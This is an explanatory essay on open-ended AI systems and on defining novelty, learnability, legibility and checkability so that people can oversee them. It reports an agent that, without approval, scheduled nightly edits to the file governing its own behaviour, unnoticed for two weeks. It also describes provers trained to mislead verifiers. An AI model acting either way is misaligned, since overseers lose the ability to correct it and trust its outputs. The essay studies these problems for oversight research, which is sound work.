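# Keeping the output of open-ended AI systems learnable and understandable to people

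## What open-ended systems are and why people may lose track of them

An open-ended system keeps producing new things and never arrives at a final answer. Biological evolution is the usual example. Over billions of years it has produced both problems, such as leaves high up on trees, and solutions to them, such as giraffes and caterpillars, and it continues to do so. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build programs with the same property. Such a program may produce game strategies, code, mathematical proofs, engineering designs or simulated environments, all of which are called *artifacts*. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential definition, in which a system is open-ended only relative to an observer, who must find its artifacts both novel and learnable.

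In most machine learning, a person chooses a problem and a way of scoring attempts at it, and an algorithm adjusts a model until the score stops rising. For example, researchers introduced ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 2009 as a test of image recognition, and neural networks began to beat people at it in 2015. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) observe in *Enhanced POET* that an algorithm gains nothing from running longer on a task it has solved, so a person has to choose the next one. An open-ended algorithm generates new problems itself while it searches for solutions to the current ones, so it has no natural stopping point.

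This changes what its supervisor can predict. The supervisor of a Go program may not foresee its moves but knows that they serve to win the game. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about reward in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents. When a system is trained on a fixed reward, people can at least predict that it will favour behaviour that earns a lot of that reward. An open-ended system gives them no such basis for prediction.

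Open-ended systems borrow several standard techniques. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error, making actions more likely if they led to reward. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, trained this way. An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses or constructs the agent's next tasks based on what the agent can already do.

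Self-play supplies new challenges for a long time, but only within the rules of one game. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of self-play on a fixed task such as Go would yield a system able to write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment has to change as well.

### POET

POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, puts that conclusion into practice in a deliberately simple setting. The agent is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, and a small neural network controls its hips and knees. It earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. The environment is an obstacle course described by a short list of numbers: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A run begins with one flat course paired with one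 walker whose network has random settings. POET then repeats a loop.

POET begins by making new courses out of old ones. It alters only courses whose walker already scores at least 200 points (230 counts as solving the course). It randomly changes some of the numbers that describe such a course, producing up to 512 variants at a time, and runs a walker on each. It discards variants as too hard if the walker scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300. Among the rest, it gives priority to the courses least like those it has had before. At most 20 courses stay active, and new ones replace the oldest.

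Next, POET trains every walker on its own course. It tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored better.

Every so often, POET also tests each walker on the other courses. If a walker from another course outscores the current one, a copy of it takes over. In one case, the walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which was good enough there. POET then made a variant of the course with small stumps and trained a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept stumbling until, after several hundred rounds of training, it stood up and jumped over the stumps. POET copied that walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffling one and went on to score 349. With the same amount of training, the shuffling walker reached 309.

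Wang and colleagues checked whether simpler methods could have done as well. They took three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, five times. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. A second comparison trained walkers on a series of gradually harder courses leading to the target, with the same computing budget as POET. This often worked for the easiest class of targets but fell short on the harder ones. When they switched off the copying of walkers between courses, POET solved none of the hardest class. These comparisons somewhat favour POET, since the targets all came from courses it had already solved, and Wang and colleagues concede that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. But the comparisons do support the narrower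 claim that useful skills came from courses nobody would have thought to include in a curriculum.

POET's novelty is bound to end because its stumps and gaps have a maximum size, which limits how difficult its courses can get. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues replaced the short list of numbers with a small neural network that draws far more varied terrain. They also changed the test of novelty so that a course counts as new if it ranks the existing walkers in a different order from earlier courses, whatever its terrain looks like. These changes extend the limit, but Hughes and colleagues still expect POET to level off once its agents can solve every terrain that the environment's description allows.

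### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) describes the second system, the Adaptive Agent or AdA. POET evolves its environments as it runs, whereas AdA draws them from a large set generated in advance. Each task combines a three-dimensional world with a game, which has a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. In one task, the agent must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates one, while bringing the wrong pair together destroys what the agent needs, and the agent can't see the rules. The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to get 25 billion tasks, from a space they estimate at more than 10<sup>40</sup>.

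Most tasks drawn at random from such a stock would be too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. The curriculum therefore keeps an archive of at most 1,000 promising tasks. One time in five, on average, it trains the agent on a task from the archive. Otherwise it draws a new task from the stock and scores it without training the agent on it. The score is based on how large the agent's errors were in predicting its own future reward during its last attempt at the task. If the errors are still large after several attempts, the agent probably has more to learn. A new task replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if its score is higher.

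During training, the agent gets between one and six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory does not, so reinforcement learning favours agents that use the early attempts to find out the hidden rules and the later ones to exploit them. The training tasks grew more complex as the agent improved, although the selection rule did not include complexity as a criterion.

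Extra attempts raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 tasks it had never met. Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to 100 human players, and AdA's scores rose with practice about as steeply as theirs. The comparison is rough because the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever comes up in the training tasks.

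Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of the AdA agent during training as the system's artifacts. A person watching them sees new skills appear and can follow the sequence because of the order of the tasks. However, they judge that the novelty began to level off after about a month, because the range of tasks and the size of the network were limited, and that AdA would almost certainly not count as open-ended with ten times the computing power.

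Bauer and colleagues, however, report in the original paper that AdA had still not converged after about five weeks of training, one for a smaller teacher model and four for AdA itself. They count this in favour of open-ended methods. Both accounts can be true, since scores may keep rising slowly long after the agent has stopped showing new kinds of skill. But the one-month figure is an interpretation of the training results, and no experiment measured when a human observer stopped finding anything new.

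### Language models as generators

POET and AdA both eventually stop producing anything new because their designers specified the space of possible environments in advance, and that space is limited. Widening the space is easy, but most of what a wide space contains would interest no one. Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, offer a way to search it by doing two of the jobs in an evolutionary loop. As generators, they take an existing artifact, such as a prompt or a piece of code, and write a meaningful variation on it, whereas POET could only make small random changes to numbers. As selectors, they judge which variations to keep, and because they learned from an enormous body of human writing, their judgements reflect to some degree what people find interesting. Hughes and colleagues use the term *proxy observer* for a judge inside the system that steers what it produces.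 One of their examples is FunSearch, which evolves computer programs that express new mathematical results.

By 2026, Sheth and colleagues could list applications in coding, scientific discovery, robotics and the generation of game worlds. They describe a case, from a report published that year, of an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets language models act on a user's behalf. The agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. It proposed and adopted the change without anyone approving it, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed that its behaviour had drifted. Sheth and colleagues see such agents as forerunners of fully open-ended systems, which they say are not yet in wide use.

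Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, doubt that current systems are open-ended in any strong sense. They think AI excels at searching within a frame that people have supplied, including its vocabulary and test of success, but rarely introduces a new concept that changes the frame. They note that machine discovery has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easy and automatic. If they are right, people will find it harder to keep up later than they have so far. The worth of a new concept may become clear only after years of use, as happened with entropy, and no existing test can score it when it first appears. Cao and Yang make this point about automatic evaluators, but human overseers would be in much the same position.

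### Why overseers may fall behind

People can guide an open-ended system, or judge when to stop it, only if they understand at least part of what it produces. Hughes and colleagues expect understanding to become harder as the artifacts grow more complex. Anyone can see that a POET walker has learned to stand up, but no one can understand a program of many thousands of lines, or a proof built on unfamiliar concepts, at a glance.

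Open-ended systems can also change faster than people can follow. POET was a small experiment on 256 processor cores, yet each of its three main runs replaced resident walkers across its courses more than 9,000 times in about ten days. Someone following every replacement would have had roughly a minute and a half for each, working day and night. More processors would shorten that interval, but people would not read any faster. The OpenClaw case suggests that people can miss even simple changes. The agent added simple instructions to a configuration file, and they went unnoticed for two weeks.

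Inspections also don't stay valid for long. Sheth and colleagues point out that finding today's artifacts safe is little evidence that later ones will be, because the system tends to move away from what it has already made. Reconstructing how a particular artifact came about is difficult too, since a small difference early in a run can change everything after it.

One response is to let a system produce only new things that people can understand and learn from. Whether that would work depends on mathematical, psychological and engineering questions. What does it mean for an artifact to be learnable, and for whom? Is being learnable the same as being easy to read, or possible to check? Have people learned anything from machine discoveries, and can a program predict how much they would learn from the next one? How much capability does a system lose under such a rule, and how would anyone notice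 output that only seems clear? What happens to the rule once the most valuable discoveries are ones that no person can understand?

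## Novelty and learnability, defined relative to an observer

Whether people can learn from an artifact depends on who they are and what they already know. Hughes and colleagues therefore define open-endedness relative to an observer, who watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict the next ones. The observer can be a person, a company, a government or a computer program. The definition requires the artifacts to be learnable, meaning that seeing more of them improves the observer's predictions, and novel, meaning that there are always harder-to-predict artifacts to come, so the observer has more to learn. Hughes and colleagues take the idea from Lisa Soros, a researcher in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in computers), who expected people watching such a system to "be surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

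### The two conditions

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer has a statistical model that predicts any later one. A loss function compares the model's prediction of artifact T with the actual artifact and gives a higher number for a worse prediction. Hughes and colleagues write this number as ℓ(t, T). For example, ℓ(10, 50) is the loss on the fiftieth artifact for an observer who has seen the first ten. Because the system may behave randomly, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which one could estimate by running many identical copies of the system and averaging their losses.

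The novelty condition is:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here t stays fixed, so the condition concerns an observer who stops learning now. Every future artifact is followed, though not necessarily right away, by one that this observer finds harder. The loss need not grow without limit, since it could keep rising towards a ceiling it never reaches. Hughes and colleagues point to a similar idea in economics, George Shackle's "potential surprise" (1949), which is how surprised a person would be by an event if they still saw the world as they do today.

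The learnability condition is:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability holds the artifact fixed while the observer's experience grows. An observer who has seen more artifacts must, on average, predict every later artifact with less error. This condition is demanding because it fails if seeing the tenth artifact doesn't help the observer predict the fiftieth.

Hughes and colleagues use the loss function to represent whether artifacts are interesting, since neither formula addresses it directly. Their example is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The student cares about a paper's method but not whether its font was predictable, so a loss function for this student would count errors about methods and ignore errors about fonts.

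### Televisions, aircraft and Go

Some reinforcement learning agents earn reward for encountering things they fail to predict. In the noisy television problem, a standard example in research on curiosity, such an agent may keep watching a screen of random static because it can never predict it. A definition of novelty based on surprise alone would count the static as always new.

Hughes and colleagues show that static on a screen fails their test. Suppose each dot takes one of 256 brightness levels, all equally likely. Even a perfect predictor then needs 8 bits on average to record a dot. An observer who starts with wrong assumptions might need 9, and would approach 8 as it learned that the levels are equally likely, which is all there is to learn about static. The static is therefore learnable, at least for a time. In Hughes and colleagues' account, the novelty runs out once the observer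 has learned the distribution. Their formula is stricter and excludes static from the beginning, because at any given moment every future frame is equally hard to predict.

They also consider a television that someone occasionally switches to a new channel with its own arbitrary distribution. Each switch surprises the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so learnability fails. The details depend on how the person chooses the channels. If they all come from one pool, the observer may in time learn what the pool contains, but then the expected loss jumps at the next switch and stays level afterwards, so novelty fails. If the channels get ever stranger with no pattern, novelty holds but learnability fails, so the television is not open-ended in either case.

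A system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues picture a mouse, a student of aerospace engineering and a superintelligent alien looking at a series of aircraft designs. The mouse may find each design new, but it can't grasp the principles behind them, so earlier designs don't help it understand later ones. The student finds the designs new and learns from them. The alien understands every design but already knows so much about flight that none of them surprises it.

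Hughes and colleagues count the designs as learnable for the alien. But their formula measures learnability by how much an observer's predictions improve as it sees more designs, so the designs are not learnable for an alien whose predictions are already perfect.

Go provides a real example, in which the artifacts are successive versions of a program during its training. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised and beat professional players, and a study of professionals suggests that they learned from it. An average player finds the versions of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, novel at an earlier stage of training than a professional does, but eventually stops learning from them because their style becomes too unusual. An imaginary oracle who already knows the perfect strategy, and predicts only how often each version will beat that strategy, finds none of them novel.

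The Go example fits the formula only loosely. Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo's play is novel because professionals would rarely have chosen its moves, and learnable because people who study it win more often. These are two different measures, but the formula requires the same loss function for both conditions. A player may win more games against a program without getting any better at predicting its moves. Open-endedness also doesn't show that a program has explored the whole game. Hughes and colleagues cite researchers who searched for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

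They also applied the definition to language models, judging in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed dataset fails in the same way as the static, because an observer who can model the data will eventually stop being surprised. They acknowledged that developers retrain models on new data and that the text in each request can lead a model to combine ideas in new ways, so the argument applies less clearly to models in use.

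### An observer who learns and still falls behind

A simple invented example shows how little the two conditions guarantee. Suppose that the expected loss is

ℓ(t, T) = T − t/2.

Each artifact is one unit harder than the last, and each artifact the observer has seen makes all later ones half a unit easier. Novelty holds because, for any fixed number t of artifacts seen, the loss on artifact T + 1 is larger than the loss on artifact T. Learnability holds because the loss on a given artifact always falls as t grows. The system is therefore open-ended for this observer.

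However, consider how well the observer predicts the very next artifact. Just before artifact T appears, it has seen all T − 1 earlier ones, so its loss is

ℓ(T − 1, T) = T − (T − 1)/2 = (T + 1)/2.

This is 5.5 for the tenth artifact, 50.5 for the hundredth and 500.5 for the thousandth, and it grows without limit. Although the observer learns from every artifact it sees, each new one is harder for it to predict than the last.

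More generally, if each artifact seen removes c units of difficulty, where c is between 0 and 1, the loss on the next artifact is (1 − c)T + c. This loss stays constant only if c = 1. Even at c = 0.99, it climbs from 1 on the first artifact to almost 11 on the thousandth. Both conditions hold for every positive value of c, so they don't distinguish an observer who keeps pace from one who falls steadily behind. Someone supervising the system would want a further condition, such as a fixed upper limit on the loss on the next artifact.

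Such a limit means little unless the loss has meaningful units. The novelty and learnability conditions only compare losses with each other, so they still hold after any rescaling that preserves the order. If each loss x in the example is replaced by x/(1 + x), the system is still open-ended, but the loss on the next artifact becomes (T + 1)/(T + 3), which never reaches 1. The observer understands the artifacts no better than before. A loss measured in bits can also mislead, because a longer program has a higher loss even for a reader who follows each line as easily as before. A more useful measure would be the share of test questions about an artifact that a person answers wrongly.

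Limited memory makes things worse. Suppose that the observer can benefit from at most m artifacts, so that

ℓ(t, T) = T − min(t, m)/2.

While t is below m, nothing changes. Once t reaches m, the loss stays the same after the observer sees another artifact. The learnability condition requires the loss to fall, so it fails, although novelty continues. The table gives the loss just before an artifact appears.

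| Artifact | Loss with no earlier artifacts seen | Loss with unlimited memory | Loss with memory for 100 artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 100th | 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 500.5 | 950 |
| 10,000th | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 9,950 |

By the ten-thousandth artifact, the observer with limited memory does hardly better than someone who has seen nothing. Real forgetting can do more damage, since new material may push out something the observer still needs. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order. The reader keeps finding something new, and knowing one topic helps with the next, until their memory is full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will then struggle with the article on the chain rule. If the articles covered only a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader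 would finish them all and there would be no more novelty.

People get around the limits of memory by compressing what they know and dividing it among many people. A community may therefore count as an observer with a much larger m than any of its members. The example suggests that this only postpones the failure, unless the community's capacity keeps growing along with the number of artifacts. A machine with a larger memory could also keep finding its own output open-ended long after people had stopped learning from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that, for safety, human observers matter most.

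They handle such limits by adding a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended for an observer if it meets the conditions for t and T below τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them no matter how large τ is. Their estimate of about a month for DeepMind's AdA agent is a horizon of this kind. The novelty formula works if the harder artifact T′ may appear after τ. If T′ must also appear before τ, no system can qualify, because the last artifact before τ has nothing after it within the horizon.

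Hughes and colleagues also offer a weaker version of learnability, since a single confusing artifact would break the strict one. In place of an expected loss that always falls, it requires only that the loss will probably fall:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ,

where P is a probability and δ a small number. If δ is 0.05, further experience may fail to help in up to one case in twenty. They leave open whether δ should stay constant or depend on t, t′ and T. It makes a difference for long runs, because a constant δ tolerates setbacks at the same rate for ever, whereas a δ that shrinks as t grows would require an experienced observer to suffer fewer of them. This version would fit human learners better, as people do sometimes come away from a new example more confused. It would not help the observer with limited memory, whose loss is certain not to fall once t has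 reached m.

### Compression and earlier definitions

The idea that interest lies between the fully predictable and the random is older than this definition. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a theory of curiosity based on *compression progress*. In Cao and Yang's summary, an agent keeps a record of its experience and a model that compresses the record. When the agent improves the model, the same record takes fewer bits to store, and the reward is the number of bits saved. If a newly noticed pattern shortens a record from 1,000 bits to 800, the reward is 200. Random static brings no reward because no model can shorten it, and neither does familiar material, because the agent has already compressed it. The agent therefore seeks experiences that it can't yet compress but could learn to.

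Compression progress and learnability both depend on improvement, but Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for finding shorter descriptions of its past, while Hughes and colleagues' observer must get better at predicting artifacts it has not seen. Compression progress is also a quantity, so it could show that an observer is learning less and less from each artifact. The learnability condition would not show this, because it requires only that the loss keep falling, by any amount.

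Hughes and colleagues restate their definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using what it has seen so far. Novelty means that if the observer stops updating its code, then for any artifact, some later one takes more bits to encode. Learnability means that a longer history always shortens the code for a later artifact. They conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions.

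Taken literally, the code-length version of learnability is much stricter than the original. A string has a whole number of bits, so each artifact the observer sees must shorten the code for every later one by at least one bit. For example, going from one artifact seen to 1,000 must shorten the code for the 1,001st by at least 999 bits, so that code must be at least 999 bits long for an observer who has seen only one. The same reasoning applies to every artifact, so code lengths for that observer grow without limit, and learnability alone guarantees novelty. Learnability doesn't guarantee novelty in the original version, because a loss can keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts. Using average code lengths, which can be fractional, would avoid the problem.

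Hughes and colleagues also allow codes that reproduce an artifact only to within a margin of error, so that the observer can ignore details. The result may then depend on the margin. To avoid picking a single margin, they propose comparing whole curves that plot the required code length against the allowed error.

The closest forerunner of their definition appeared a year earlier in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended for an observer if, at every point in time, it will later generate something the observer considers new. They don't require learnability, and they leave the meaning of "new" to the observer, so TV static can count as open-ended for an observer who considers each frame new.

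Sigaud and colleagues themselves point out some trivial cases in which a process never runs out of new goals. It could set an agent the goals of counting to 1, to 2, to 3 and so on, or ask a robot to travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. They suggest either making the observer more demanding about what counts as new or requiring the process to keep inventing new kinds of goal as well as new goals. Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition also excludes the counting case, because an observer who has noticed the rule can predict every later goal.

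Both definitions concern an endless future, which no experiment can observe. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting the new goals an agent discovers over time and extrapolating the curve. If the total levels off, the agent is not open-ended, but even logarithmic growth would qualify. Logarithmic growth adds as many new goals between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 as in the first 1,000 steps, so in a run of ordinary length it would be hard to tell apart from a curve that is about to flatten.

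Hughes and colleagues' two conditions differ in how hard they are to test. One reliable measurement showing that more experience did not reduce the expected loss can refute learnability. No finite run can refute novelty, because a harder artifact might always come later, or confirm it.

### How subjective the definition is

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They applied several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulation in which strings of symbols act as molecules, and concluded that researchers should study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of only trying to quantify it. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) note in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* that the field has no agreed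 measure of open-endedness.

Hughes and colleagues disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and think that an observer outside the system makes measurement possible. Their definition answers part of the objection, because the observer updates its model after every artifact, and the loss rises when the current model predicts new artifacts poorly. But the observer never updates the loss function. Hughes and colleagues insist on fixing it in advance, without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, make up more interesting ones and declare the system open-ended based on those.

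This rule prevents cheating, but it also fixes in advance what counts as a difference between two artifacts. An observer who predicts only how often a Go program wins will not notice a new style of play that wins equally often. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, attributes the long disagreement over definitions to this problem. Most definitions require researchers to choose what to measure beforehand, while open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate.

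Cao and Yang's doubt about scoring new concepts extends to compression progress, which rewards a concept only for making an agent's experience easier to predict. The same doubt applies to any fixed loss function. But human readers often change their minds about what matters in a field as they learn it.

Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition but remark that it introduces subjectivity, because different observers can judge the same artifacts differently. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once someone names the observer. For example, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended for professional Go players by measuring how well those players predict its artifacts. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people directly, using language models as judges, or running a learning algorithm that predicts each artifact from those before it.

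The other reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. Hughes and colleagues present this as an open question and mention Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Observers whose predictions eventually come close to this ideal would come to agree. Even if all reasonable observers would do so, little would follow for people, since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and what such observers agree on after unlimited experience need not match what a person can learn in a working life.

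The reply that names the observer is stronger, but it leaves an important decision to whoever chooses that observer. A program may be open-ended only for a specialist, a whole profession or another AI system. The definition even allows a system to be its own observer, which is how Hughes and colleagues describe AlphaGo because it trained by self-play. People therefore can't judge from a claim of open-endedness whether they could learn from a system until they know who the observer is and which loss function applies.

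### Amendments and rivals since 2024

Later work has often used the definition with little change. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, restates the novelty condition exactly and argues that its training method satisfies the definition. Sheth and colleagues amend it slightly by taking the expected loss over randomness in the observer as well as in the system. This suits human observers, who differ from one another and learn unevenly, but it means that the condition can hold on average while some individuals learn nothing. The inequalities are the same, so the worked example, in which the observer falls further behind with every artifact, still satisfies them.

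Other proposals do not use prediction error. In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), the observer is an individual with a set of propositions about what is possible, and a process is open-ended if that set keeps gaining new propositions. This allows for new concepts, which a fixed loss function may miss. But the definition itself does not require the individual's existing knowledge to help with the next proposition, so it has no counterpart to learnability.

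A second group of proposals concerns the system alone, without an observer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a test of whether a system's novelty continues to exceed what a fixed, finite description of it could generate, and treats a positive result as evidence only of lasting novelty. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that no single machine can pass such a test forever, because every physical system is finite. On this view, unlimited novelty would have to come from outside the individual system. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, which includes a time horizon, a finite system can still be open-ended for longer than any person will watch it.

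In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. Sigaud and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in their own definition. Zhu and Van Roy work with *bandits*, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on facts the agent does not know. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level is the amount of information about those facts that an agent needs to reach it. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time.

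Large rewards are not enough for this. If an agent has 1,000 actions to choose from, about 10 bits suffice to identify the best one, however large its reward. An unlimited number of actions isn't enough either, because the average bit-equivalent grows at most logarithmically if the value of each action gives no information about the value of the others.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does qualify, the *insatiable linear bandit*. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, so only about 16% are worth turning on. The agent chooses which switches to turn on and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. It can always increase its reward by finding more good switches. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent guesses the hidden values and acts as if the guess were right, fails here. In any such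 guess, infinitely many untried switches look good, and the expected reward falls towards minus infinity as the agent turns on more of them. An agent that considers only the first M switches can never use more than M bits. The method that works starts with a few switches and considers more as it learns.

This definition is precise, and an agent that satisfies it must keep learning things useful for earning reward. So far it covers only bandits, in which actions do not change the situation the agent faces next, and Zhu and Van Roy name this as a limitation. It also does not include an observer, so an agent could satisfy it by continuing to learn about its environment while the people watching learned nothing.

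## How learnable differs from legible, checkable and explainable

The learnability condition that Hughes and colleagues propose requires only that an observer predict later artifacts better after seeing more of them. People who supervise an AI system usually also want to read its output, find out whether it is right and know why it works. Researchers call these properties *legible*, *checkable* and *explainable*, respectively. None of these three properties or learnability guarantees another, and none guarantees that anyone understands the artifact.

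### Predictable but unexplained

The operators of an electricity grid might watch the program that controls its power stations for a year and predict its next moves a little better every month. They might learn, for instance, that it cuts output at one coastal plant an hour before the evening peak. The program's decisions are then learnable for them, but they may not know why the cut helps, whether a different one would work better, or what the program would do in a kind of storm it has never encountered.

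Anyone can read published lottery results, check them against a recording of the draw and explain how the machine picked the balls. But the results are not learnable, because past draws don't help anyone predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues expect that once artifacts become too complex for people to oversee, the system will also stop being learnable for them, and therefore stop being open-ended. If that were always true, overseers could tell from their worsening predictions that they understood the system less. The grid example shows that it depends on the loss function. A loss that counts errors in predicting the program's next move can keep falling while the operators understand none of the reasons for those moves. The loss would track their understanding only if it counted wrong answers to questions about why the program works, and somebody would have to know enough to write those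 questions.

Even complete information about an artifact may not explain it. In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, the computer designer Daniel Hillis describes using simulated evolution to produce number-sorting programs that were much more efficient than any he could write. He could see every line of their code, but he couldn't explain why those instructions put numbers in order. He compares them to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred nerve cells and all the connections between them, but still can't explain how the system works. Hillis thinks people understand things by turning them into stories about causes and effects, and that some things are too complicated for such a story.

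However, Hillis could test whether his programs worked. He evolved test cases alongside them, so that the tests came to expose the flaws in programs that were good but not perfect. This pushed the programs towards correctness without making them easier to read. For some sorting programs, testing can even prove correctness. Suppose a program consists of a fixed series of steps that compare two numbers and swap them if necessary. By the zero–one principle, if it correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it will sort every list. For lists of 16 numbers, that means only 65,536 tests. Running them all can prove that the program is correct, but it doesn't help people understand why.

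### Legible outputs and explained ones

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an explanation legible if people, or another trusted system, can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They compare a legible explanation to a written court opinion, which lets others examine the reasons for a decision. Their example of an illegible output is code for bitonic sorting, a method suited to computers that do many operations at once. A very capable AI system might write such code because it is short and fast, although people would struggle to follow it.

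Legibility depends on the reader and the time available, and it can involve several skills. For code, Kirchner and colleagues mention tracing what a program does, finding its bugs and summarising its purpose. In their experiments, they measured how accurately people could judge, in a short time, whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct.

A legible argument can still be wrong. For example, if a and b are equal and not zero, then a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. Every line is short and familiar, and a reader who looks for the mistake will soon find it, because a − b is zero and division by zero is undefined. If the mistake were hard enough to spot that a careful reader missed it, the argument would seem just as clear, but it would not be legible in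 Kirchner and colleagues' sense.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at its output, whether or not its reasoning was sound. A model might guess an answer from patterns in its training data and then write a tidy derivation that is legible but doesn't explain where the answer came from. Conversely, an accurate account of a model's internal calculations may be too long for anyone to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, correctness matters more than understanding. That is reasonable for a single answer but less convincing for an open-ended system, whose supervisors also have to decide what it should work on next.

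Robotics researchers had already used "legible" differently, to describe robot movements that reveal the robot's goal. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* traces this use to 2013 work on robot arms that take exaggerated paths so that people can tell which object they are reaching for. The most predictable path is the most efficient one, but it may leave the goal unclear until the end.

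Persiani and Hellström model an observer who watches a robot's first few moves and considers each possible goal. For each goal, the observer divides the effort needed for the best plan by the effort needed for the best plan that includes the moves seen so far. The goal's probability is proportional to e<sup>R/τ</sup>, where R is this ratio and τ sets how strongly the observer expects efficient behaviour. Suppose a robot arm can reach either of two cups with 10 units of effort. If its first moves suit both cups equally well, each has a probability of 50%. If it swings out to the left instead, reaching the left cup might take 11 units in total and reaching the right one 16. The ratios are then 10/11 and 10/16, and with τ at 0.1 the observer is about 94% sure that the arm is heading for the left cup. The robot has used one extra unit of effort to make its goal clear, but a person who knows the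 goal still doesn't know whether the plan will work. Persiani and Hellström found that legible plans were generally less efficient, by amounts that varied with the kind of task.

### What checkability guarantees

Checkability involves a *prover*, which produces solutions, and a weaker *verifier*, which judges them. Let x be a problem and π(x) the prover's solution. For any solution z, correct(x, z) is 1 if z ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier gives z a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues require two conditions for checkability.

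Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.

Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family as π and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover is always right and always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that no similar prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, even by producing misleading solutions on purpose. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nature is not trying to deceive the scientists who run experiments. People who check the work of an AI system may face deception, since training can reward a model for being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues trained some provers to mislead their verifiers, and the provers' solutions also became harder for people to judge.

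Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes up being checkable with being right. A system might solve 60 problems out of 100, give a sound proof each time, and fail on the other 40. It is not checkable under the original definition because it is sometimes wrong. Kim and Lee's version only requires that whenever the prover is right, the verifier accepts its solution:

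for every x, if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.

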